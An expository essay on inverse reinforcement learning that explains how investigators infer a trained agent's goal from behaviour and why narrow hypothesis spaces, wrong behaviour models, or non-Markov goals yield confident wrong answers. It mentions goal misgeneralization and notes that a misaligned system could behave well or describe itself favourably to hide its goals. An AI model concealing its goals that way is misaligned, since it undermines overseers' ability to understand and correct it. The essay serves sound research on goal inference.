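# Reward hypothesis spaces too narrow to represent the goals trained agents learn

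## What does an investigator assume when inferring a trained agent's goal from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of using an agent's behaviour to infer the reward it is pursuing. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, written by a programmer, that scores situations with numbers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent until its behaviour collects a high total. Ng and Russell brought IRL to machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they intended it for modelling how humans and animals learn and for obtaining reward functions with which to build capable machines.

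A third use of IRL is to examine machines that already exist. A trained agent is a policy that a learning algorithm has produced. Nobody wrote its goal down, so an investigator, who may be a person or a program, tries to infer it from the agent's behaviour. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) recommends IRL for probing the reward models produced by training on human feedback. Many IRL experiments have had other subjects, though, so it matters whether the demonstrator, meaning whoever produced the behaviour, was a human, a planner that computes the best actions for a known reward, or a trained agent.

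An IRL method can only return a reward from a fixed set of candidates, called its hypothesis space. The hypothesis space is misspecified if it contains no reward equivalent to the agent's real objective. Whether it is misspecified depends on choices the investigator makes before observing the agent.

### The decision process

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) uses a gridworld in which a simulated robot must reach a charging station, avoid lava and, if it gets wet, dry itself on a towel before charging. A smaller version is enough for the definitions here, a ring-shaped corridor of eight squares that the robot enters at square J through a one-way door. The charger is three moves to the right of J, or five moves to the left. The towel is two moves to the left of J, on the longer route to the charger.

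A Markov decision process has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in s′ after taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. In the corridor the state is the robot's square and the actions are left and right. A policy π assigns to each state a probability for each action. The discounted return of a run is

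R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

so later rewards count for less. The value V^π(s) is the return that one should expect on starting in s and following π. The Q-value is the expected return from taking a particular action first and following π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), summed over s′.

Q* is the Q-value under the best policy. Suppose the charger gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, no other square gives any reward, and γ is 0.9. Then Q* at J is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 for turning right and 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90 for turning left.

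### From behaviour back to a reward

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as finding the reward that best explains a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), given a decision process with its reward function removed. The investigator supplies everything else, including the states and the transition probabilities. The answer is rarely unique, a problem called partial identifiability. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and many nontrivial rewards usually fit as well.

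To get anywhere, the investigator restricts the candidates. The classic restriction is the linear reward of Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

R(s) = θ · φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s).

Each φᵢ is a feature, a measured property of the state, such as "this square holds the charger". The investigator picks the features by hand, and the method finds the weights θ. The value of a policy π is then θ · μ(π), where μ(π) is the vector of expected discounted feature totals under π. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on an optimal planner in a gridworld and on one of themselves driving a simulated car.

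Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over rewards where other methods return a single one. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start from a prior P(R) and update it on the observed actions D with a model of how the agent chooses:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)), summed over all actions a′

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R), multiplied over all observed steps i.

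The first line is the Boltzmann likelihood, with Q* computed for the candidate reward R. Its rationality parameter β is how closely the investigator assumes the agent optimises R. Under the charger-only reward, the probability of turning right at J is 0.5 when β = 0, 0.80 when β = 1, and 0.999 when β = 5.

The formula is still the usual choice; *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it as the standard model. The evidence that *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites for it comes from human behaviour, and a neural network's mistakes may not follow the same pattern.

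### What these choices exclude

A reward outside the hypothesis space has prior probability zero, so by Bayes' rule its posterior probability is also zero, no matter what the agent does or how long anyone watches. A hypothesis space can be too narrow because it lacks a feature, lacks memory, or concerns the wrong variables.

An investigator first assumes a set of features that can express the agent's goal. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator had fifteen features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. Their introduction lists "not changing lanes too often" among the things that drivers weigh up. No weights on the fifteen features can express this preference, because the features describe where the car is and don't record that it has just changed lanes. More generally, if two policies collect the same feature totals μ, every weight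 vector θ gives them equal value, so an agent that prefers one to the other has a goal outside the hypothesis space.

Dropping linearity helps only partly, because the list of features stays the same. Levine, Popović and Koltun's *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011) lets the reward be a nonlinear function of the features, which allows for combinations such as "speeding matters only near a school". But where the reward is a function of the features, as in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two states with identical features must receive the same reward for the same action. In a small process, the investigator can avoid this restriction by giving every state-action pair its own feature, which Abbeel and Ng point out makes the reward fully general. Ramachandran and Amir similarly used one free number per state, but left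 actions out of the reward to avoid overfitting.

The description "fully general" applies only among Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. A Markov reward cannot favour doing A before B unless the state records whether A has happened. Ramachandran and Amir's choice model also assumes that the demonstrator's policy has no memory of earlier steps.

The investigator also makes an assumption about what the states describe. The investigator's simulator may log positions while the agent receives camera images. A reward over logged positions presupposes a goal about the world, while a reward over images presupposes a goal about what the agent sees. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), whose observed agents are game players trained by reinforcement learning, proposes that states should represent the hidden state of the environment rather than simple observations.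 This is a design choice and provides no evidence about what the observed players pursue.

The corridor example shows how much the inferred goal depends on these assumptions. Suppose the investigator records twenty runs. In ten, the robot reaches the door over dry floor, then turns right at J and goes straight to the charger. In the other ten, it goes through a puddle before the door, then turns left at J, passes over the towel and reaches the charger by a longer route.

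If the hypothesis space contains only rewards that are linear in what the current square holds, every candidate gives the left turn at J the same probability whether the robot is wet or dry, because the robot's square is the same in both cases. A candidate fits best when it makes the two turns equally attractive, which a weight of 1.71 on the towel does by making both worth 7.29. The twenty observed turns then have a probability of (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. Under this reward, the robot likes chargers, mildly likes towels, and chooses at random at J.

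The candidate rewards could instead depend on history, for instance through a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks events and assigns reward accordingly. One candidate gives a reward of 10 at the charger unless the robot has touched water and not touched the towel since. With a high β, the twenty turns have a probability close to 1 under this candidate, and the investigator infers that the robot's goal is to charge while dry.

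A different investigator notices that the robot carries a moisture sensor and searches over rewards defined on the robot's observations. A reward of 10 for reaching the charger while the sensor reads "dry" fits the behaviour just as well, and would make a certain sensor reading part of the robot's goal.

The last two accounts predict different behaviour only in a new situation. If the sensor sticks on "dry", a robot that wants to charge dry, and remembers the puddle, still detours to the towel, while a robot that wants the "dry" reading takes the short route. An investigator whose hypothesis space included one of these goals but not the other would have found a near-perfect fit and seen no reason to test further. How the failings are classified also depends on what the investigator records as part of the state. If the state had included wetness, a plain Markov reward could have represented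 the goal of charging dry, so what looked like a lack of memory in the reward can also be described as a feature missing from the state.

The investigator also computes the Q-values with their own transition function T, so the method assumes that the agent shares the investigator's model of how the world works. If the agent is mistaken about the world, the method attributes the resulting behaviour to the agent's reward or to noise.

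### Why the training reward does not settle the features

One shortcut for inferring a trained agent's goal is to take the features from the reward that trained it. Ramachandran and Amir assumed something similar in their experiments, which used random decision processes of 10 to 1,000 states. One of their two demonstrators was a planner that looked a fixed number of steps ahead, and the other was a Q-learner that they stopped training slightly before it reached the optimal policy. They scored the inferred reward by its distance from the training reward, which assumes that the agent had acquired that reward as its goal. This assumption carries little risk in their setting, because the agent acts in the same small process in which it learned and the hypothesis space allows a separate reward value for every state. It is riskier for a neural network that meets situations unlike its training.

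*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how two settings of a network's parameters can both score well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on accidents such as the random starting values. This can happen even with a flawless reward function. In one of the paper's gridworlds, agents were rewarded for collecting apples and penalised for colliding with monsters. After the monsters had gone, the agents kept gathering protective shields at the expense of apples. An investigator who copied the features from that training reward would include apples and collisions but not shields.

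Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not the network represents that goal internally. The shield-gathering would also fit an agent that wants only apples and expects the monsters to come back. If that is the explanation, the features were adequate and the investigator's T was wrong.

An investigator who lists the features an agent might care about from its instructions can miss some, just as one who lists them from the training reward can. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a gridworld and a prompt that told it to reach a goal square. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. In these runs, the model reached the goal 98.9% of the time but picked up the key 17% of the time.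 About 97% of its actions were optimal, and 75% of the few that were not went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had absorbed an association between keys and progress in games. A reward built from the prompt alone would have no term for keys.

### How a trained agent differs from a human demonstrator

Data on human behaviour is scarce. Abbeel and Ng had two minutes of driving, or 1,200 samples, for each style they wanted to imitate. Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets an experimenter choose the environments in which to watch an agent, but still tries to limit the number of experiments because observing an agent may require substantial resources. A trained agent is usually easy to observe, because the investigator can start it in any state the simulator allows and run it as often as needed. Arghal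 and colleagues ran their model ten times on each of 300 random grids and estimated its action probabilities by counting. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which is about learning from a human expert, shows how to pool such evidence. Given the reward, runs in different environments are independent, so the investigator can multiply their likelihoods and compute a single posterior from all the runs.

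Repeated observations help an investigator choose among the candidate goals already under consideration, but they don't add new candidates. Observing an agent in one environment, however many times, also doesn't determine what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for an agent that perfectly predicts the effects of its own decisions in the environment where it is observed. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. Two different internal models of the disease fit everything an observer could record, yet they recommend opposite treatments once a second drug holds the patients' blood pressure fixed. Being able to vary the environment is therefore more useful to an investigator than being able to repeat observations in the same one.

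The investigator can also read a trained agent's internals, which nobody can do with a human driver. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to decode the contents of each grid square from the model's activations, with about 70% accuracy. They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the decoded one, which suggests that many apparent failures to pursue the goal were errors about the layout. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since there are only four possible moves, and over all moves the real grid predicted the model's choices better than the single decoded map did. Even so, the decoded map provides evidence about the agent's beliefs, and so about T.

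With a trained agent, the investigator loses the demonstrator's own account of the goal. Abbeel and Ng's driver could describe each style in a sentence, such as keeping to the right lane and leaving the road to avoid a crash, and a reader can compare the inferred weights with that description. A network that outputs only steering commands can't describe its goal. A language model can, but its description is another output of the policy under examination. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with misaligned goals could behave well when doing so serves those goals. It could also describe itself favourably for the same reason.

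## What does the inference return when the true goal is not among the candidates?

Bayes' rule gives no probability to a reward outside the hypothesis space, and the probabilities of the candidates inside it must add up to one. If every candidate is wrong, the inference therefore still returns an ordinary-looking posterior over them. It cannot return "none of these", and the posterior usually becomes more concentrated as data come in.

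### The closest candidate wins

Statisticians have studied this situation since the 1960s. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates in a set of parameter values called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the model, the values the prior allows, and the true distribution of the observations. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) describes more precisely where the posterior concentrates given a random sample, which is near the candidates with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth.

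This divergence measures how badly a candidate distribution q predicts data that really come from p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ), summed over all outcomes x.

It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. To see why it picks the winner, compare two candidates R₁ and R₂ after n independent observations:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + n × (average log-likelihood under R₁ − average log-likelihood under R₂).

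As the number of observations n grows, the average log-likelihood under a candidate distribution q approaches −H(p) − D(p ‖ q), where p is the true distribution. The entropy H(p) is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the smallest divergence D(p ‖ q) has the highest average. Its log-odds against the other candidates grow in proportion to n, while the prior contributes only a constant. The inference therefore settles on the candidate with the smallest divergence, whether or not the truth is among the candidates.

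### An agent that wants B

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. One of them has feature B, and the agent always takes that one. The investigator has never thought of B and records only feature A, which also belongs to exactly one option in each choice. In 80% of the choices, the same option has both features.

The investigator considers two rewards. "Wants A" assigns 1 to the option with A and 0 to the other, and "indifferent" assigns 0 to both. Under the Boltzmann likelihood with β = 2, an agent that wants A takes the A option with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881. The average log-likelihood per choice is 0.8 × ln 0.881 + 0.2 × ln 0.119 = −0.527. The table compares this figure with those for some alternatives.

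| Candidate | β | Average log-likelihood per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | any | −0.693 |
| Wants A | 2 | −0.527 |
| Wants A | 1.39 (fitted) | −0.500 |
| Wants B (not in the hypothesis space) | 2 | −0.127 |

Anyone who can see B knows each choice in advance, so H(p) is zero and the divergences are these averages with the sign flipped. The agent doesn't care about A at all, yet "wants A" diverges less from its true behaviour than "indifferent" does, by 0.166 per choice. Ten typical choices would move even odds to about 5 to 1 in favour of "wants A", a hundred to about 16 million to 1, and a thousand to about 10⁷² to 1.

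The winning candidate can also change with β. If A and B coincide in only 70% of choices and β stays at 2, "indifferent" beats "wants A", because an agent that wanted A with a β of 2 would be unlikely to miss it three times in ten. After a hundred choices, the odds are about 29 to 1 in favour of "indifferent", even though the agent pursues its true goal without mistakes.

An investigator can avoid this by fitting β along with the reward. With 80% agreement, the best fit makes the predicted rate of A choices exactly 0.8, so e^β/(e^β + 1) = 0.8 and β = ln 4 = 1.39. The inferred agent wants A and errs one time in five. The real agent is perfectly consistent, but this model fits the recorded data as well as any model could. A surprisingly low fitted β can serve as a warning, but here the investigator would need a reason to expect a higher one. Fixing β at 2 and fitting the weight on A gives the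 same predictions, because only the product of the two matters. The weight is then 0.69, and the agent appears to like A mildly.

The same thing happened to the corridor robot, which had a reason for every turn at J but came out as choosing at random.

The mistake leads to wrong predictions if the agent moves to an environment where A and B always belong to different options. "Wants A" then gives a probability of 0.88 to the option the agent never takes, so predicting the more likely option fails every time. If the investigator keeps updating after the first hundred choices, "indifferent" becomes more probable than "wants A" after twelve choices in the new environment. If the hypothesis space also contains "avoids A", which assigns a reward of −1 to A, that candidate becomes the most probable after 183. The investigator has then held three confident and incompatible views of an agent whose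 goal never changed. Each was the closest available for the mix of situations seen so far, which fits Berk's point that the limit depends on the actual distribution of the observations.

The posterior may not converge in any sense. Berk gives an example in which it keeps moving within the asymptotic carrier. A small change to the A/B example has a similar effect. Suppose A and B coincide in exactly half the choices and the only candidates are "wants A" and "avoids A". Both are equally far from the truth, and each choice is equally likely to move the log-odds by 2 in either direction. After a hundred choices, the odds favor one candidate by more than a million to 1 in about half of all sequences. Chance alone determines which candidate that is, so a second investigator with fresh data from the same agent could become just as confident in the opposite conclusion.

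### Ambiguity is a different problem

Partial identifiability also leaves an investigator unsure of the agent's goal, but because several candidates fit the behaviour equally well. Suppose the hypothesis space does include B, and A and B have coincided in every choice so far. "Wants A" and "wants B" have identical likelihoods, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior, no matter how many more such choices the investigator observes. This uncertainty is visible in the posterior, and observing one choice in which A and B conflict would largely resolve it.

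When B is missing from the candidates, the posterior has no such spread. A conflict between A and B still counts against "wants A", but the lost probability goes to "indifferent" or "avoids A". In an Alignment Forum essay, Steinhardt and Evans likewise describe identification problems as related to misspecification but distinct from it. They note that active learning, in which the investigator chooses what to observe, can help with identification. When a feature is missing, a well-chosen test can expose the failure, but someone still has to think of B.

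The data can fail to single out one reward even when the agent's true goal is not among the candidates. Berk's carrier, the set of values on which the posterior concentrates as data accumulate, may contain more than one value, so an investigator can be left with several rewards that fit equally well and are all wrong. A posterior spread over several rewards is therefore not evidence that one of them is correct.

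### When the behaviour model is wrong instead

In the A/B example, the main fault was in the list of candidate rewards. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied a different fault, in which the candidates include the true reward but the investigator is wrong about how the agent turns its reward into actions. They prove theorems and don't test a demonstrator, and they focus mainly on inferring human preferences.

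*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) treats a behaviour model as a function from rewards to policies. The agent has a true reward R* and acts according to a model g, so the investigator observes the policy g(R*). The investigator assumes a model f and looks for a reward R_h with f(R_h) = g(R*). If f and g differ, f is misspecified. This setup assumes the limit of infinite data, where the investigator knows the policy exactly.

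Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then define when the error is tolerable. Given a distance d between rewards, f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold for all rewards in the candidate set:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
3. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too.
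4. f and g are not the same model.

Condition 1, the main one, requires any reward that the investigator might return to lie within ε of the true reward. Condition 2 requires the same when the model is correct, to exclude cases where one error happens to cancel another. Condition 3 rules out the investigator observing behaviour that is impossible under f.

The distance d is the STARC distance. It first removes from each reward everything that cannot affect how the reward ranks policies. This includes potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step for some function Φ, and any shift of reward between possible next states that leaves the expected reward unchanged. It then scales both rewards to length one and takes half the Euclidean distance between them. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. A reward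 of zero, which ranks all policies equally, is 0.5 away from every reward that ranks some policies above others, so an investigator can always achieve an error of 0.5 by returning the zero reward without looking at the data.

Some errors in the model are harmless. An investigator who uses the Boltzmann model with the wrong β still recovers the agent's full ranking of policies, because changing β has the same effect as rescaling the reward. For many more agents, the inferred reward at least has the same optimal policies as the true one. This holds for any agent that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest, such as one that takes its best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. By contrast, Skalse and Abate found that a model which assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any misspecification.

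Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that, for essentially any model of interest, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor γ or the transition function T can leave the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, which is no better than concluding that the agent is indifferent. In 2022, they had presumed that a nearly correct γ or T would yield a nearly correct reward.

A version of Skalse and Abate's own example shows how a small error in the discount factor γ can leave the inferred reward far from the true one. An agent can go from s₀ to s₂ directly or through s₁. Take any reward R₁, and make R₂ by adding 900 to the step from s₀ to s₁ and subtracting 1,000 from the step from s₁ to s₂. At γ = 0.90, the changes cancel at s₀, since 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, and the agent behaves identically under both rewards. At γ = 0.91, the detour is worth 10 less under R₂ than under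 R₁, which may be enough to make the direct route better. With larger numbers, the difference can outweigh everything else in the reward. So if the agent discounts at 0.90 and the investigator assumes 0.91, either reward could be the true one given the observed policy, but the two are very different at the investigator's discount factor, and the inferred reward can't be close to both.

Errors in T have a similar effect. On a slippery grid, the action "right" might move the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of those moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so no behaviour on the slippery grid can distinguish them. On a grid without slipping, "right" always moves the agent straight right, which earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

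Skalse and Abate also show that the standard noisy models are not robust to arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy, such as those that come from estimating it with a finite sample. This result is less alarming than the ones for γ and T. The simplest proof compares a tiny reward with its negative, which both produce almost random behaviour but rank policies in opposite order. Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that suitable assumptions about the true reward could rule out such cases. Assumptions of this kind don't help with γ and T, because for every true reward there is another that produces the same behaviour but differs greatly from it once γ or T changes.

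These are worst cases, and they don't show how often an inference goes badly wrong. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who took their behaviour models from psychology. In these experiments, a wrong model could also cause large errors in the inferred reward, but reducing the misspecification reduced the error.

### What carries over to a missing reward

Skalse and Abate let the candidate set be any subset of the possible rewards, but they assume that it contains the true one. Their bounds therefore do not apply when an agent's goal is B and every candidate concerns A.

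Skalse and Abate's framework does show where such a case falls outside the theory. If the investigator's states record B, no reward on A can reproduce a policy of always taking B, so condition 3 fails. Skalse and Abate call the outcome undefined in this situation unless one knows more about the algorithm. For Bayesian IRL, the Kullback-Leibler result identifies the candidate that the algorithm will favour. If the states don't record B, "wants A" with β = 1.39 reproduces the recorded behaviour exactly, so the wrong reward solves the investigator's equation f(R_h) = g(R*).

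A narrow candidate set can even be an advantage in their setting. A wrong γ causes trouble when the set contains pairs of rewards that look alike under one discount factor and different under another, and a small enough set may contain no such pair. Skalse and Abate give the example of reward functions that reward only a single transition, where a wrong γ does no harm. But they later add that it is hard to restrict the set this way while making sure it still contains the true reward. Narrowing the set to protect against a wrong γ makes it more likely that the agent's goal is missing.

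The guarantee also extends to a set of "likely" rewards, such as sparse ones. The inference succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the true reward lies in the set with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm prefers rewards from that set, and the model is robust on it. The theorem gives no guarantee when the true reward is outside the set, which happens with probability δ. Nobody has a good way to estimate δ for a trained agent, since training can instil goals that the designers never listed.

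### Good predictions from a wrong goal

Steinhardt and Evans argue that checking predictions is a weaker way to detect a missing goal than it looks. In their example, a person does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time. A model with the right goal could score 100%, but slight errors about how the person plans could bring it below 99%, and selecting the most accurate model would then discard it. The selected model would also wrongly predict that the person carries on with the boring task when a shortcut to the goal appears.

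In the A/B example, the inference can also return the wrong goal after someone adds B, the true goal, to the hypothesis space, if B is measured with slight error. If A and B agree on 99% of choices and the investigator's detector for B picks the wrong option in 2% of choices, A predicts the agent's behaviour better than the detector does. With β fitted for each candidate, a thousand choices then favour "wants A" over "wants B" by about 10¹⁸ to 1.

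Steinhardt and Evans also ran an inference on a simulated human. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. The investigator knows that the work lowers her utility by 1 unit and infers the reward R she attaches to finishing. A rational agent would do the task on the first day or never, so after six days of delay, a model that assumes noisy optimality assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that Alice doesn't care. When she finally does the work, the model fits the whole sequence with a high level of noise, and its estimate of R returns to roughly where it began. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which rewards lose value steeply with a slight delay, never assigns a high probability to her not caring. The error here was in the behaviour model, but the noise parameter absorbed the mismatch just as the fitted β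 did for the agent that wants B.

One objection is that a correct account of the goal should better predict fine details, such as which boring tasks the person chooses and how they fit together. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but point to a precedent from language modelling. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet the models that best predicted the next word treated language as a linear sequence. The tree structure mattered mainly in rare cases, so modelling it correctly hardly improved the score. They suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward. In the A/B example, those are the choices where A and B conflict, but an investigator who has never thought of B has no reason to single them out.

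Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would continue even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he expects to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of hypothetical situations, but Steinhardt and Evans think it may still be false. In their view, standard IRL would not recover a person's true values even with unlimited data from random counterfactual scenarios. Whether this argument applies to a trained agent depends on what "goal" means. Under Shah and colleagues' behavioural definition, a theory that correctly predicted the agent's behaviour in every situation could hardly be wrong about its goal. If the goal is instead something the network represents internally, an investigator could predict every action and still misidentify it.

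## Which goals can no Markov reward express?

An investigator who thinks of a missing feature can add it to the candidates, but features of the current step can't capture every goal. Unless the states are redefined, some goals can't be expressed by any Markov reward, even one that assigns a separate number to each combination of state, action and next state. The evidence for this is mostly theorems, which don't involve a demonstrator.

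The theorems were a response to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined how far this holds when the signal is a Markov reward. They imagined a designer, Alice, who can convey a task to a learner, Bob, only by choosing a reward. An investigator does the reverse, inferring the task from Bob's behaviour. If no Markov reward conveys the task, an investigator who considers only Markov rewards has a misspecified hypothesis space.

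### Three kinds of task

To show that rewards miss some tasks, one needs a definition of a task that doesn't already mention rewards. Abel and colleagues use three, all for an environment with finitely many states and actions and a fixed start state s₀:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every deterministic policy is either acceptable or not. A reward realises the task if all acceptable policies have the same value at s₀ and every other policy has a lower one.
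- **An ordering of policies.** The task ranks some pairs of policies as better, worse or equal, and may leave other pairs unranked. A reward realises the task if the values at s₀ agree with every ranking.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** The task ranks runs of a fixed length in the same way, and a reward realises it if the discounted returns of the runs agree.

An ordering of policies can express more than a choice of best policy can. Abel and colleagues give the example of a textbook gridworld with a goal square and a fire. If the task is only to follow the best policy, standing still forever and walking straight into the fire are equally wrong, but an ordering can rank standing still higher.

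Under a looser definition, a reward realises a set of acceptable policies if each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy, even if the acceptable policies differ in value.

The main theorem is that, for each of the three kinds of task, some environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward can realise. Not every environment has such a task. With a single state, for instance, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest realises any set of acceptable policies.

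### Two states and two actions

A two-state environment is enough for the proof. The agent alternates between states s₀ and s₁ whatever it does, and in each state it picks action a₁ or a₂. The policy π₁₂ takes a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁, and the other three policies are named the same way. The task is to use each action in exactly one state, so π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable while π₁₁ and π₂₂ are not. Abel and colleagues compare this to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

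Because actions don't affect movement, every policy visits the two states on the same schedule. Let d₀ and d₁ be the discounted numbers of visits, which are 5.26 and 4.74 when γ = 0.9. The value of a policy at the start is then

Vᵢⱼ = d₀ r(s₀, aᵢ) + d₁ r(s₁, aⱼ).

If the reward also depends on the next state, r stands for its average over next states, and nothing else changes. Adding up the values in pairs gives

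V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁,

since each side contains the same four terms. Now suppose π₁₂ and π₂₁ are both optimal, with value M. The left side must then equal 2M, and since neither V₁₁ nor V₂₂ can exceed M, both equal M. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal makes the two unacceptable ones optimal as well. The looser criterion doesn't help, because if both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the two sums could not be equal.

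The looser criterion does make a difference if π₁₁ is also acceptable, leaving π₂₂ as the only bad policy. Any reward that gives the three acceptable policies equal values also gives π₂₂ that value. But a reward of 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ gives π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁ and π₂₂ values of 10, 5.26, 4.74 and 0, so the bad policy ranks last.

Abel and colleagues note that changing the discount factor or transition function would not make XOR expressible. A Markov reward for taking a₁ in s₀ cannot depend on what the agent does in s₁, but the task is about how the two choices relate.

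A more natural task of this kind is "always move in the same direction" on a grid whose states are positions. The acceptable policies are always left, always up, always right and always down. No Markov reward can rank all four above every other policy. If one of them, say "always left", is not optimal from every square, then changing its action in a single square can improve it somewhere without making it worse anywhere. The changed policy is at least as good as "always left" but doesn't keep to one direction. If all four are optimal from every square, then every direction is optimal in every square, so policies that mix directions are optimal too.

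If the state also recorded the agent's previous move, a Markov reward could encourage the agent to repeat it. Similarly, recording wetness in the state would let a Markov reward express the corridor robot's goal.

### Finding a reward, or showing that there is none

For any given task and finite environment, a computer can settle whether a Markov reward exists. Let ρ(s, a) be the discounted number of times that a policy is expected to take action a in state s. The policy's value at the start is then

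V(s₀) = Σ R(s, a) ρ(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

The numbers ρ follow from the policy and the environment, so the value is linear in the unknown rewards. Demands such as "this policy must beat that one" become linear inequalities, and a linear program, a standard method for optimising under such inequalities, can solve them. For a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues proceed as follows:

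1. List the "fringe", meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute ρ for every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require that all acceptable policies have equal value and that every fringe policy falls short of it by at least ε.
4. Choose the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards realise the task, and otherwise no Markov reward does.

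The fringe is much smaller than the set of all policies. Four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies, but each has only eight neighbours that differ from it in one state. Checking the fringe is enough because a series of single-state improvements leads from any policy to an optimal one, which must be acceptable under these constraints. If the series starts from an unacceptable policy, it must include a fringe policy. The starting policy is therefore no better than that fringe policy, which the constraints make worse than every acceptable policy.

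In the XOR task, the fringe consists of π₁₁ and π₂₂. Step 3 requires V₁₁ + V₂₂ to be at least 2ε smaller than V₁₂ + V₂₁. Since the two sums are equal, ε cannot be positive, so the program reports that no reward exists.

The program works only if rewards can be any real number. For orderings of policies, Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem that allows only finitely many reward values is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

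Abel and colleagues also estimated how common inexpressible tasks are. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in a small environment and ran the program on every set. The environments usually had four states, three actions and random transitions, and the sets usually held two policies. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible. Fewer were expressible when the sets held more policies or when the policies in a set differed more, although they warn that such trends may not hold in other environments. The result suggests that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to contrived examples, but it doesn't show how often a trained agent's goal is inexpressible, because trained agents' goals are unlikely to resemble random sets of policies.

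Abel and colleagues also ran one test with a trained agent. They used the program to write a reward for the gridworld with the fire, where moves now slipped sideways 35% of the time and the two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. A Q-learner trained on this reward quickly learned an acceptable policy. When trained on the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on policies that were, on average, slightly further from the acceptable ones. Both rewards favor reaching the goal and avoiding the fire, but they make different policies optimal.

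### One task in several environments

An investigator who pools evidence from several environments assumes that a single reward describes the agent in all of them. Abel and colleagues prove that there may be no such reward, even when a suitable reward exists for each environment separately.

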